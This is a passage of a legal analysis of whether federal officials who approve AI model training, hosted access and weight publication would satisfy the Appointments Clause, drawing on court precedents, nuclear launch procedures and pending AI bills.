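The Director's review still comes before the ruling takes effect, because a patent claim survives until any appeal is over. Most of the other leading cases follow the same order. In *Edmond*, a higher court had to review every death sentence, and military law also required the President's approval before an execution. In *Braidwood*, insurers had at least a year before a new recommendation bound them. There are exceptions, such as prison sentences in the Coast Guard, which can start before the appeals end. None of these opinions makes review before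 a decision takes effect a constitutional requirement.

*Braidwood* is the closest precedent for review before release. The Supreme Court repeatedly described the health secretary as able to review or block recommendations "before they take effect". The Secretary could also make the interval before they took effect longer than the one-year minimum. A superior who can extend the deadline is unlikely to run out of time, and Congress could give the Secretary of Energy the same power over AI releases.

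Control after the event has some value. Justice Kavanaugh also quoted *Myers*, the 1926 case about the Oregon postmaster, for the point that a superior may dismiss an official because of a past decision. Officials who know this will be more careful next time, but a laboratory's first mistake with published weights could itself be serious.

Defenders of later review could also cite Justice Thomas's example of an FBI agent who uses deadly force in an emergency. Nobody thinks FBI agents need Senate confirmation, even though a shooting cannot be reversed. But the agent may have only seconds to decide, and no law stops a superior from ordering the agent not to shoot. Publishing weights takes days or weeks of preparation, which leaves plenty of time to ask the Secretary.

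Courts could therefore treat two similar statutes differently. The first lets the administrator publish weights immediately and lets the Secretary review the decision afterwards. If *Arthrex* applies outside adjudication, that arrangement would probably be invalid for weights, because the Secretary could reverse the decision but could not recall the published weights. The second puts the Secretary in charge and lets the Secretary stop any release beforehand, but sets no waiting period. It would probably be lawful, because the test in *Edmond* is what a superior has the legal power to do. A waiting period would still be worth adding to the second statute, because without one the Secretary might learn of a release too late to stop it.

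### A brokerage expelled before its appeal

One federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, treated the timing of review as a constitutional matter in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.* (2024). The case concerned FINRA, a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerages generally have to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. FINRA had ordered Alpine, a brokerage, to stop mishandling customers' money. It then accused Alpine of disobeying and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it.

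Alpine could have appealed an expulsion to the SEC, which would have considered the case from scratch. But the expulsion would have taken effect immediately. The SEC could suspend it during the appeal but did not have to, and Alpine might have had no customers left by the time the SEC ruled. In November 2024 the court ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had passed. FINRA could continue its hearing in the meantime.

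The ruling rested on the private nondelegation doctrine, not the Appointments Clause. Under that doctrine, Congress may not let a private body use government power unless a government agency supervises it. The court thought Alpine would probably win its argument that expulsion without prior SEC review broke this rule. Alpine also argued that FINRA's hearing officers were federal officers with invalid appointments, but the court did not decide that claim because Alpine had not shown that the hearing itself would do it irreparable harm. Judge Justin Walker disagreed in part and would have halted the whole proceeding. The Supreme Court refused Alpine's petition on 2 June 2025, according to its docket for *No. 24-904* (2025), but the refusal does not mean that the justices agreed with the lower court.

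*Alpine* gives only indirect support to a challenge against an AI release official. It was a preliminary ruling about a private organisation, and a court may reasonably want tighter control over private regulators than over federal officials who already answer to a superior. It also protected a firm that was about to lose its business, whereas nobody loses a licence when a government laboratory publishes its own model. Even so, the court's practical point, that review can come too late to help, applies equally well to releasing model weights. The SEC had full power to reverse FINRA, but that power would have been worth little to a firm that had already closed.

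Congress had avoided this problem for the accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund*. When someone appeals one of that board's penalties to the SEC, the penalty is on hold unless the SEC orders otherwise. By statute, a FINRA penalty takes effect during an appeal unless the SEC puts it on hold. Paragraph 4 of the draft clause follows the accounting board's model by putting a release on hold during a review.

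### Who approves a nuclear launch

The federal government already has procedures for approving activities that could do great harm if they went wrong, including launches of spacecraft that carry nuclear material. *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, a 2019 presidential memorandum from the Trump administration, divides government launches of these spacecraft into three tiers.

Tier I covers spacecraft carrying up to 100,000 times the amount of radioactive material that international rules allow in one common type of shipping package. The head of the sponsoring agency approves the launch. Tier II covers larger amounts, reactors that run on low-enriched uranium, and smaller sources with at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that exposes someone to between 5 and 25 rem of radiation (an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year). The agency head also decides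 on these launches, but must first consider a report from a safety board drawn from several agencies.

A launch falls into Tier III if there is at least a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a member of the public to more than 25 rem, or if it carries a reactor that uses more highly enriched fuel. The President must authorise these launches, except that the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy may authorise most civilian missions without involving the President. Requests from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies go through the national security adviser, who may only forward them to the President. The memorandum does not explain this difference, but the difference is consistent with the Appointments Clause, because the Senate confirms the director but not the adviser.

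The approving official therefore changes only at the third tier. The agency head decides at the first two, with more advice at the second. This pattern makes sense for AI, since a Secretary can decide both routine and serious cases if the serious ones get a better safety review.

Tier III also starts well below the risk allowed by the memorandum's safety guidelines, which permit up to a one-in-100,000 chance of an exposure above 25 rem. That is ten times the chance that sends a launch to the President. Senior officials therefore review some missions that already meet the guidelines. An AI statute could similarly send a model to the Secretary when it approaches, but has not yet crossed, a capability threshold.

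The comparison is weakest on estimating risk, because engineers can estimate how much plutonium a failed launch might scatter, but nobody can calculate a one-in-a-million chance that criminals will misuse a model. The fuel rule is easier to copy because it requires no estimate. A reactor with highly enriched fuel goes to Tier III however safe it looks. Similarly, the decision to publish a frontier model's weights could always go to the Secretary, whatever the test scores.

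The safety board is worth copying too. It reviews the mission's safety analysis and points out gaps, but does not repeat the work or make the decision. It starts after the initial design, early enough for planners to fill the gaps without delaying the launch. If testers at an AI laboratory heard about a missing test only during the waiting period, they might not have time to run it.

The 2019 memorandum is more useful as a model for drafting than as a guide to current procedure, because the White House has issued newer policies in the same field. These include *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) and an April 2026 memo on space nuclear power, which Nuclear News' *OSTP memo guides space nuclear plan* (2026) describes. A President can replace a memorandum at any time, and the 2019 one creates no rights enforceable in court. A waiting period before releasing AI weights would be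 more secure in a statute, which a President could not cancel alone.

### Starting up a nuclear facility

The Energy Department's rules separate the people who prepare a nuclear facility from the official who lets it start. Under Order 425.1D, issued in 2010, the contractor running a facility that needed a full review first had to check its own readiness, and a federal team then checked separately. A designated official, the start-up authorization authority, had to approve the start, though a lower-ranking official could approve less hazardous facilities. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to speed up its approval of test reactors, and it has been revising its nuclear safety orders since, so parts of the 2010 text may no longer apply.

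The reviewers sorted the problems they found into those the contractor had to fix before start-up and those that could wait. This distinction would suit a hosted AI model, whose developer can add a missing safeguard a week after release, but not published weights, because the developer cannot repair copies on other people's computers. For weights, the Secretary should either require a fix before publication or accept the problem permanently, and the signed order should record which.

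### How long each decision should wait

The right delay depends mainly on what the Secretary could still do afterwards. The periods below are suggestions, and no court has set a minimum.

| Decision | When it may take effect | If the Secretary does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training reaches a scheduled checkpoint | At once, with notice to the Secretary | Training continues |
| Training crosses a capability threshold | Two days after the administrator approves | Training resumes |
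| Wider hosted access | Five days after notice | Access widens |
| Urgent hosted access | When a confirmed official signs | Access ends after seven days |
| Publishing weights or giving them to an ally | 30 days after notice, if the Secretary signs | The weights stay private |
| Emergency stop | At once | The stop continues |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one stage of training. Engineers can test it while training continues, so routine checkpoints need not leave thousands of chips idle. If the model crosses a capability threshold in a test, the run should pause automatically. The two-day wait would also give security staff time to protect the saved copies, since a thief could make a stolen copy as public as any official release.

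Hosted access can grow in stages, perhaps from 100 vetted customers to 10,000 and then to everyone. Under the nuclear memorandum, planners do not have to repeat the safety analysis if a mission stays within limits that an earlier report covered. An AI laboratory could likewise admit more customers of the same kind without new tests, but it would have to test again before removing a safeguard or letting the model control other software. Its contracts should also let it suspend access without notice. Otherwise, the Secretary could still switch the model off, but the government might have to pay for doing so.

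Even hosted access is not fully reversible, partly because some customers may use the model's answers to train an imitation. Five days' notice gives the Secretary a chance to object to a wider release. Each stage also limits the damage a mistake can do before anyone notices it.

A 30-day review before releasing weights has some precedent. Since 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the government and then usually wait 30 days, partly because a merged company is hard to separate. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. Thirty days is also the longest period of early government access under the June 2026 executive order. This is much shorter than the year in *Braidwood*, but a Secretary who can block a release directly has no panel to replace and needs only enough time to read the record, ask questions and sign an order.

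The laboratory should announce the proposed publication on the first day. Outside researchers could then report dangers that its own testers had missed, and anyone with standing could sue before publication. The laboratory could disclose the proposal even though some of the safety record would have to stay secret.

### Stopping at once

An emergency stop, unlike an approval, often cannot wait for a confirmed official. An engineer watching a training run overnight should be able to pause it without calling anyone. The department's worker-safety rules similarly let contractors' employees stop work when they discover a serious and immediate physical hazard.

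The Appointments Clause should not be much of an obstacle, because a confirmed official can lift the stop as soon as they are reached. It is less clear whether an engineer with this power would be an officer or an ordinary employee. The Secretary could easily avoid the question by personally appointing everyone on the duty list, so that any who were officers would be validly appointed inferior officers. Congress would have to authorise those appointments by statute.

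The engineer's power also needs its own provision, because paragraph 6 of the draft clause would make an engineer's suspension void. A seventh paragraph could read:

> 7. Anyone on the duty list may immediately pause a training run or suspend access to a model to prevent serious harm. Only someone eligible to exercise the Secretary's power may lift the pause or suspension. Nobody may delete the model's weights or records under this paragraph.

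The last sentence is needed because stopping something can also be irreversible. At American launch sites, a safety officer has long been able to destroy an off-course rocket without asking a superior. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, an Air Force officer blew up its two boosters, which were still flying. When a rocket is heading for a town, the officer has no better choice. But an AI model can usually be cut off from its users and kept in storage, which preserves the evidence and lets the Secretary reverse a mistaken stop.

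A stop can still do harm, particularly if hospitals or power companies have come to rely on the model. Staff should therefore close only a single account or feature when that is enough. The Secretary should have to answer every stop in writing within three days. Otherwise, an engineer's precaution could become a permanent withdrawal that no senior official had defended.

### Forty days with one model

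Suppose the laboratory already offers a model to 300 customers through its own servers. On day 0, the release administrator approves publishing the weights, sends the complete record to the Secretary of Energy and announces the proposal. The laboratory cannot publish the weights before day 30.

On day 4 the head of safety testing, one of the listed officials who may request a review, objects that nobody has checked whether the model could help someone attack hospital equipment. The Secretary opens a review and orders the missing test. Publication must wait for the result, even if the review runs past day 30.

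Early on day 12, criminals start locking hospitals out of their patient records through a flaw in a widely used scheduling program. The National Cyber Director asks the laboratory to give hospital security teams a version of the model with fewer limits on finding software flaws. The administrator proposes opening accounts for 40 teams. The Secretary is on a long flight, so the request goes to the under secretary for AI, a Senate-confirmed official to whom the Secretary has delegated urgent reviews. The under secretary reads a two-page summary, asks the head of safety testing how the laboratory will check who is using the accounts, and signs the approval at 11 a.m., and the teams have access by noon.

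The Constitution would probably have let the administrator open the accounts alone, since a confirmed official could have closed them within minutes. The statute still requires a signature because people take greater risks during an attack, and signing electronically adds little delay. The order lasts seven days because emergency powers without an end date tend to spread to other uses. Even narrow emergency powers can be used beyond their intended purpose. In 2019, the Trump administration used the emergency exception in the arms export law to bypass the usual congressional review of 22 arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan.

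At 2:10 a.m. on day 14, the engineer on duty notices that someone is using a hospital's account to ask about a bank's network. The engineer suspends all 40 accounts and calls the under secretary. Security staff find that attackers have stolen the hospital's password. By 4 a.m. the under secretary has restored access for the other 39 teams, and the laboratory has warned the bank. The attackers keep whatever they learned before the suspension, but they have no copy of the model.

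On day 15 a White House aide suggests publishing the weights immediately, so that every hospital in the country can run the model. The Secretary refuses. The laboratory can give new hospitals access through its servers in an hour, while publication would give the attackers the same tool, and nobody could cut them off by closing an account.

The aide would have a better argument if the attack had cut hospitals off from the internet. The Secretary could then send locked computers containing the model to a few hospitals. The Secretary should have to approve each transfer personally, because someone might copy the weights from those machines. The statute could waive the 30 days only for these transfers. A waiver would not raise an appointment problem, since a confirmed official would still make the decision. A similar exception for full publication would be lawful for the same reason, but it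 is hard to think of an emergency in which publication would help defenders more than attackers.

The under secretary renews the hospitals' access on day 19 for another week, and the attack ends before the second order runs out. On day 37 the testers report that the model, with its safeguards removed, can take control of a common type of infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients. Anyone could remove the safeguards from published weights. On day 40 the Secretary changes the administrator's decision so that it allows only hosted access, and gives the reasons in a signed order that leaves out the technical details.

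### If the Secretary never answers

If the head of safety testing had instead been on holiday on day 4 and nobody else had asked for a review, a statute that treated silence as approval would let the laboratory publish the weights on day 30, perhaps before the Secretary had opened the record.

That publication would probably satisfy the Appointments Clause, since the Secretary had 30 days to review the decision. The order in *Alpine* also gives some support for treating the Secretary's silence as enough, because FINRA could expel the firm without any SEC review once the time for requesting it had passed. But the firm could protect itself by requesting review. The people whom a published model might harm would have no right to request it, and most would not know that they needed to.

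The argument for relying on the Secretary's silence is weaker if the Secretary had no real opportunity to act. A Secretary who never received the record can hardly have had discretion to review it. The waiting period should therefore start when the Secretary's office confirms receipt of the complete record, and restart if the laboratory changes the model. A one-hour waiting period in the middle of the night would be even more doubtful. A judge who considered only the Secretary's legal power might accept it, but Kavanaugh thought it relevant that the health secretary had "plenty of time".

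Requiring the Secretary's signature before weights are released, as Kavanaugh suggested for health recommendations, removes these doubts. But a cautious or distracted Secretary could then keep a useful model private indefinitely without refusing its release. Congress could set a second deadline, perhaps on day 45, by which the Secretary must sign, refuse with reasons or announce how much longer the review will take. If the Secretary missed that deadline too, the weights would stay private and the laboratory would have to report the delay to Congress.

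## Testing proposed AI bodies against the rule

A statute with a full review power and sensible waiting periods would be easy to defend, but Congress may write a less careful one. The first four structures below are hypothetical and assume that the federal government already runs the developer. The real bills and proposals after them would all regulate private developers.

### A director whose decisions are "final and not reviewable"

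Suppose the Secretary of Energy appoints a laboratory director, and the statute makes the director's release decisions "final and not reviewable". The statute has no provision on dismissal, so the Secretary can probably dismiss the director at any time.

A judge would have to decide whom the phrase excludes. Congress sometimes uses words like these only to keep disputes out of court. It can also expressly bar review by other officials, as it did for certain decisions on veterans' benefits, which "may not be reviewed by any other official or by any court". The AI statute mentions neither officials nor courts. *Braidwood* supports choosing a reasonable reading that keeps an appointment lawful, so a judge might well decide that the phrase excludes only the courts. The Secretary could then reverse the director, and the structure would be valid.

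Other parts of the statute could rule out that reading. If they let the Secretary review the laboratory's budget and hiring but not its releases, the phrase would probably exclude the Secretary too, who could then dismiss the director but not overrule a release. That arrangement is more likely invalid than valid for publishing weights, though no court has applied *Arthrex* to a laboratory's decisions about its own models. It would more likely be valid for hosted releases and training runs, because a new director could reverse the old one's decision.

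A court that found a violation would probably copy the remedy in *Arthrex* and let the Secretary overrule releases.

### A protected safety board with an absolute veto

In this structure, the Secretary appoints five scientists to a safety board and can dismiss them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The laboratory may not release a model without the board's consent, and nobody can override a refusal. The Secretary must also sign each release, so the board cannot release a model on its own.

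The government would defend the board by citing *Braidwood*, under which a superior needs the power to block a subordinate's decisions but not the power to compel them. The Secretary can block any release the board has approved. When the board refuses to approve a release, the model's status does not change and no private party loses anything.

A challenger would answer that a refusal here is more than a failure to act, because it bars the Secretary, and even the President, from using government property as they have decided. The Supreme Court has treated a veto as real governmental power before. In the 1991 airport authority case, it struck down a board of members of Congress that could veto the authority's decisions, because Congress may not give executive power to its own members. The scientists' job protection also helps the challenger, because the Secretary cannot reverse a veto or replace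 the people who cast it.

This is the closest case of the four. The board is slightly more likely to be invalid than valid, but a court could easily go the other way. If the board could also refuse licences to private companies, it would almost certainly be invalid, because a refusal would be a final ruling against a particular company.

Senate confirmation would make the appointments valid but would not give Congress the board it wanted, because after *Slaughter* the President could probably dismiss confirmed members at will. A better solution would let the Secretary override a veto after 30 days by publishing a signed order with reasons. Few secretaries would want to have signed such an order if the model later caused a disaster, so the board would keep most of its influence. Adding this override would very likely make the structure valid.

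### A chief executive who answers only to the President

Here Congress charters a corporation to run the laboratory. The President appoints its chief executive without Senate confirmation, and nobody below the President can give the chief executive orders, so the appointment is almost certainly invalid under *Edmond*. The defect affects decisions about training runs and internal use as much as decisions about releases.

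The corporation's charter would not exempt it from the Appointments Clause if the government controlled the company as closely as it controls Amtrak. A board could satisfy the clause, but only if the Senate confirmed its members and they could overrule the chief executive. The chief executive would then be an inferior officer, and Congress could let the President appoint one without Senate confirmation. The chief executive should not have a vote on the board, for the reason Justice Alito gave about Amtrak's president.

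### A director whose approvals take effect after ten days

In the last structure, the Secretary appoints a director whose approvals take effect after ten days unless a Senate-confirmed under secretary intervenes. This structure is very likely valid because the under secretary can stop every release before it happens.

This arrangement could still fail the test if "intervenes" meant only that the under secretary could comment or ask the director to reconsider, because the director could still make the final decision. The ten-day period should also stop running when no Senate-confirmed official can act. For releases that publish a model's weights, requiring a signature would be safer than treating silence as approval.

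Drafters should not rely on the title either. Congress can create an under secretary who does not need Senate confirmation, and the main AI safety bill would do so.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

None of the real proposals would set up a federal developer. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025, comes closest. The bill would have the Secretary of Energy run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. One of the programme's duties would be to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if it seemed likely to arise.

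Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary needed for the programme, possibly including a model's weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But developers would not have to pass the tests. After receiving a formal report on the risks, a developer could still release the model, so the private developer would make the final decision.

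The bill therefore raises few problems under the Appointments Clause. The Secretary could perhaps delay a release by requesting more material, but the Secretary is Senate-confirmed. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend licensing or a new agency. The question of who approves models would arise when Congress acted on that plan.

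The bill would probably not cover a laboratory inside a federal department. It applies to a "person" that develops advanced AI, and courts presume that "person" does not include the federal government. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court relied on that presumption to hold that a federal agency could not challenge a patent before the patent board. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a chartered corporation.

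### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their 2026 bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. Individuals who tried to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

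The head of a cabinet department must be a principal officer. If the Senate confirmed that person, the department's decisions would have a sound legal basis. A separate board of AI experts would give scientific and technical advice, which is allowed as long as the department can reject it.

In most designs, private developers can carry on while an office is vacant, but here the pause would continue until the department was ready. Senators who wanted a longer pause could therefore refuse to confirm the department's head. An acting head might not be available, because the Vacancies Act arguably does not apply to an office that nobody has ever held.

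The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. Destroying a company's only copy of a model is as irreversible as publishing its weights, and it deprives a private party of valuable property. *Arthrex* would very likely apply, so an inferior officer should not be able to order destruction before a confirmed official has had a chance to stop it.

### The FRONTIER Act

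The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has the most detailed chain of command of these bills. According to LegiScan, it has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the other bills, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Semafor has reported on a rival Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, but the senators had not released its text at the time.

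Under the FRONTIER Act, private developers would not need permission to release a model. The largest would have to hire a licensed private evaluator to assess how well they managed catastrophic risk. The bill defines this partly as a risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

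The emergency power is well drafted to satisfy the Appointments Clause. The Secretary must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement, because the bill expressly gives the Secretary final authority. An order takes effect when the developer receives it, and the developer then has ten days to request a hearing. A hearing officer may conduct the hearing, but the Secretary must decide the outcome within 30 days of the request. A provisional order can last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Courts can review final orders, and the bill preserves constitutional challenges to the Secretary's authority throughout.

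The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, "including the President", to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The President could still tell the Secretary what to do, as *Slaughter* implies. But White House aides and agency staff could no longer improvise a restriction among themselves for that reason, which officials seem to have done in June 2026.

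The Under Secretary's other powers are less secure. The bill has the Secretary appoint this official without a Senate vote, so the Under Secretary must be an inferior officer. Yet the Under Secretary would write the rules for developers' safety plans, license evaluators and revoke their licences, and could raise the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers. The bill does not expressly let the Secretary reverse any of these decisions.

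An evaluator that had lost its licence would be a good plaintiff, since licensing is a form of adjudication. It could argue that because Congress expressly gave the Secretary the final decision on emergency orders but not on licences, the final decision on licences must belong to the Under Secretary. The government would reply that the emergency provision only makes clear that the Secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary, can act without the Under Secretary's agreement. Nothing in the bill bars the Secretary from reviewing licences, and the Secretary could presumably dismiss the Under Secretary at will.

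After *Braidwood*, the government would very likely win. But the plaintiff's argument is good enough to cause years of uncertainty about who may license evaluators. Congress could prevent that uncertainty by adding one sentence that lets the Secretary review any decision of the Under Secretary.

The bill as written would not be a sufficient safeguard for a federalized developer, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If a federal laboratory lawfully published a dangerous model, the laboratory could argue that the Secretary of Commerce had no emergency power over it.

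### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal oversight in June 2026. OpenAI's plan would require a federal centre to evaluate each frontier model before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the centre could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The company, rather than a federal official, would therefore make the final decision on release.

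Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger system and compared it to the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Independent testing would be mandatory, and the government could block or delay a dangerous release. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Khan adds that the government could reverse a release that failed. Congress would have to decide which official held these powers. If it copied the FAA closely, it would choose a Senate-confirmed administrator inside a cabinet department, and that arrangement would be valid.

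The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which *Politico* published in October, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to stop a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

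A court could act only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of the company's framework into legislative language. But the framework would let the government block a model, whereas the draft would only let it ask a judge to do so.

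The draft would very likely satisfy the Appointments Clause. A judge would make the binding order, and the executive branch would decide only whether to ask for one, a decision the Secretary of Commerce could supervise. If the department never filed a petition, it would have failed to act, which *Braidwood* excuses. The draft's critics worry instead that the procedure would make dangerous models harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised revisions.

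This procedure would make little sense for a federally run developer. A Secretary in charge of the laboratory could order it to stop, and courts seldom hear lawsuits between two parts of the executive branch.

### A FINRA for AI

Several influential people would prefer to give much of the work to a private body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that the SEC supervises. Google proposed a version for AI in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, but its success will depend on design choices not yet made.

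*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Mark Thomas, 2026) contains the most detailed design. Every US company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join. Member companies would elect some of the board's members, and the board would have two or three more independent members than company-elected ones. The body's technical staff would draft safety rules, and its enforcement staff would examine models before release. A developer that disagreed with a finding could eventually appeal to the board, then to a supervising federal agency, then to a court.

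The agency would have to approve every new rule. It could also write its own rule if the body failed to produce an adequate one, and could hold developers accountable directly. But only the board could dismiss its members. Mark Thomas regards this as an advantage. Since *Slaughter* lets the President dismiss the heads of independent agencies, a private board may be the best remaining protection against sudden political changes.

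The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates in favour of free markets, argues that a FINRA-like regulator for AI would be unconstitutional. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026), one of its lawyers, argues that FINRA exercises real executive power when it writes rules for brokers, examines them and enforces federal law against them. Morgan contends that only officers appointed under the Appointments Clause may use that power, and that FINRA has no such officers. A copy of FINRA for AI would have the same defect, or as Morgan puts it, "the presidency can't be privatized". The foundation made the same argument against FINRA in a friend-of-the-court brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

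Defenders can reply that a supervising agency makes the final decisions. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court reasoned that the producers worked under the commission and did not set the prices. Mark Thomas's agency would similarly approve each rule before it took effect and could overturn the board's rulings on appeal. Morgan acknowledges that the SEC can approve, edit or veto FINRA's rules, but does not explain why that is not enough.

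The reply is good but incomplete, because supervised officers must still be validly appointed. If a court decided that the board's members were federal officers, the agency's veto would help show that they were inferior officers. But the President, a court or a department head would still have to appoint them, and an election among AI companies would not meet that requirement. The defenders therefore need to show that the members are not officers at all.

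The body's board members could probably make final decisions on training and releasing frontier models. The body would probably not be part of the government under *Lebron*, because the board would choose its own independent members and the agency could only veto them. A court would then ask whether a private body was using government power without enough supervision, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Alpine*, where it left a similar Appointments Clause claim against FINRA undecided.

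After *Alpine*, it matters whether the agency can act before a private body's decision causes harm. An earlier version of Mark Thomas's *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) would have let the private body suspend a model itself, and would have let minor rule changes take effect before the agency reviewed them. If the suspended model were a company's main product, the company could make much the same complaint as the expelled brokerage. The July version is safer because the body would handle lighter sanctions and leave most suspensions and large fines to the agency.

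A developer will appeal if its model fails, but nobody has a reason to appeal if it passes, so an appeals process would leave approvals unreviewed. The July design lets the agency act against violations, but a company that had passed every test would not have committed one. The company might also publish the weights before the agency could tighten the rules. The statute should therefore let a Senate-confirmed official at the agency stop any model the body has cleared.

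With that addition, a FINRA for AI would probably be lawful, though the litigation over FINRA makes this conclusion less certain than those about the bills. An arrangement that let the private body make final decisions on rules or releases would very likely be unconstitutional. Congress could avoid the dispute over whether the members are officers by copying the accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund*, whose members the SEC appoints and can dismiss. The members would then be validly appointed inferior officers, but the board would lose the independence from government that makes a private body attractive.

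A voluntary body would raise fewer questions. Mark Thomas suggests the President could start one under the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to cooperate on national defence without breaching competition law. The body would draft testing guidelines, and the government would buy AI only from companies that followed the guidelines the government had approved. A company that refused would lose federal customers but could still release its models.

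### The verdicts compared

| Body | Runs or regulates developers | Who has the last word | Valid under the Clause? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director, "final and not reviewable" | Runs one | The director, if the phrase excludes the Secretary | Probably not for weights; probably for training and hosted access | Moderate |
| Protected board with a veto | Runs one | The board, when it refuses | Slightly more likely not | Low |
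| Chief executive under the President alone | Runs one | The chief executive, unless the President steps in | No | Very high |
| Director with a ten-day wait | Runs one | The confirmed under secretary | Yes | High |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Regulates private ones | The developer, if it takes part in testing | Yes | High |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Regulates private ones | The head of the new department | Yes, with Senate confirmation | High |
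| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Regulates private ones | The Secretary of Commerce | Yes | High |
| FRONTIER Act: rules and licences | Regulates private ones | The Secretary, on the likelier reading | Yes | Fairly high |
| OpenAI's plan | Regulates private ones | The developer | Yes | High |
| Anthropic's framework | Regulates private ones | Whichever official Congress chooses | Yes, if that official is confirmed or properly supervised | High |
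| Anthropic's leaked bill | Regulates private ones | A federal court | Yes | High |
| FINRA for AI, with prior agency control | Regulates private ones | The supervising agency | Probably | Moderate |
| FINRA for AI, without it | Regulates private ones | The private body | No | High |
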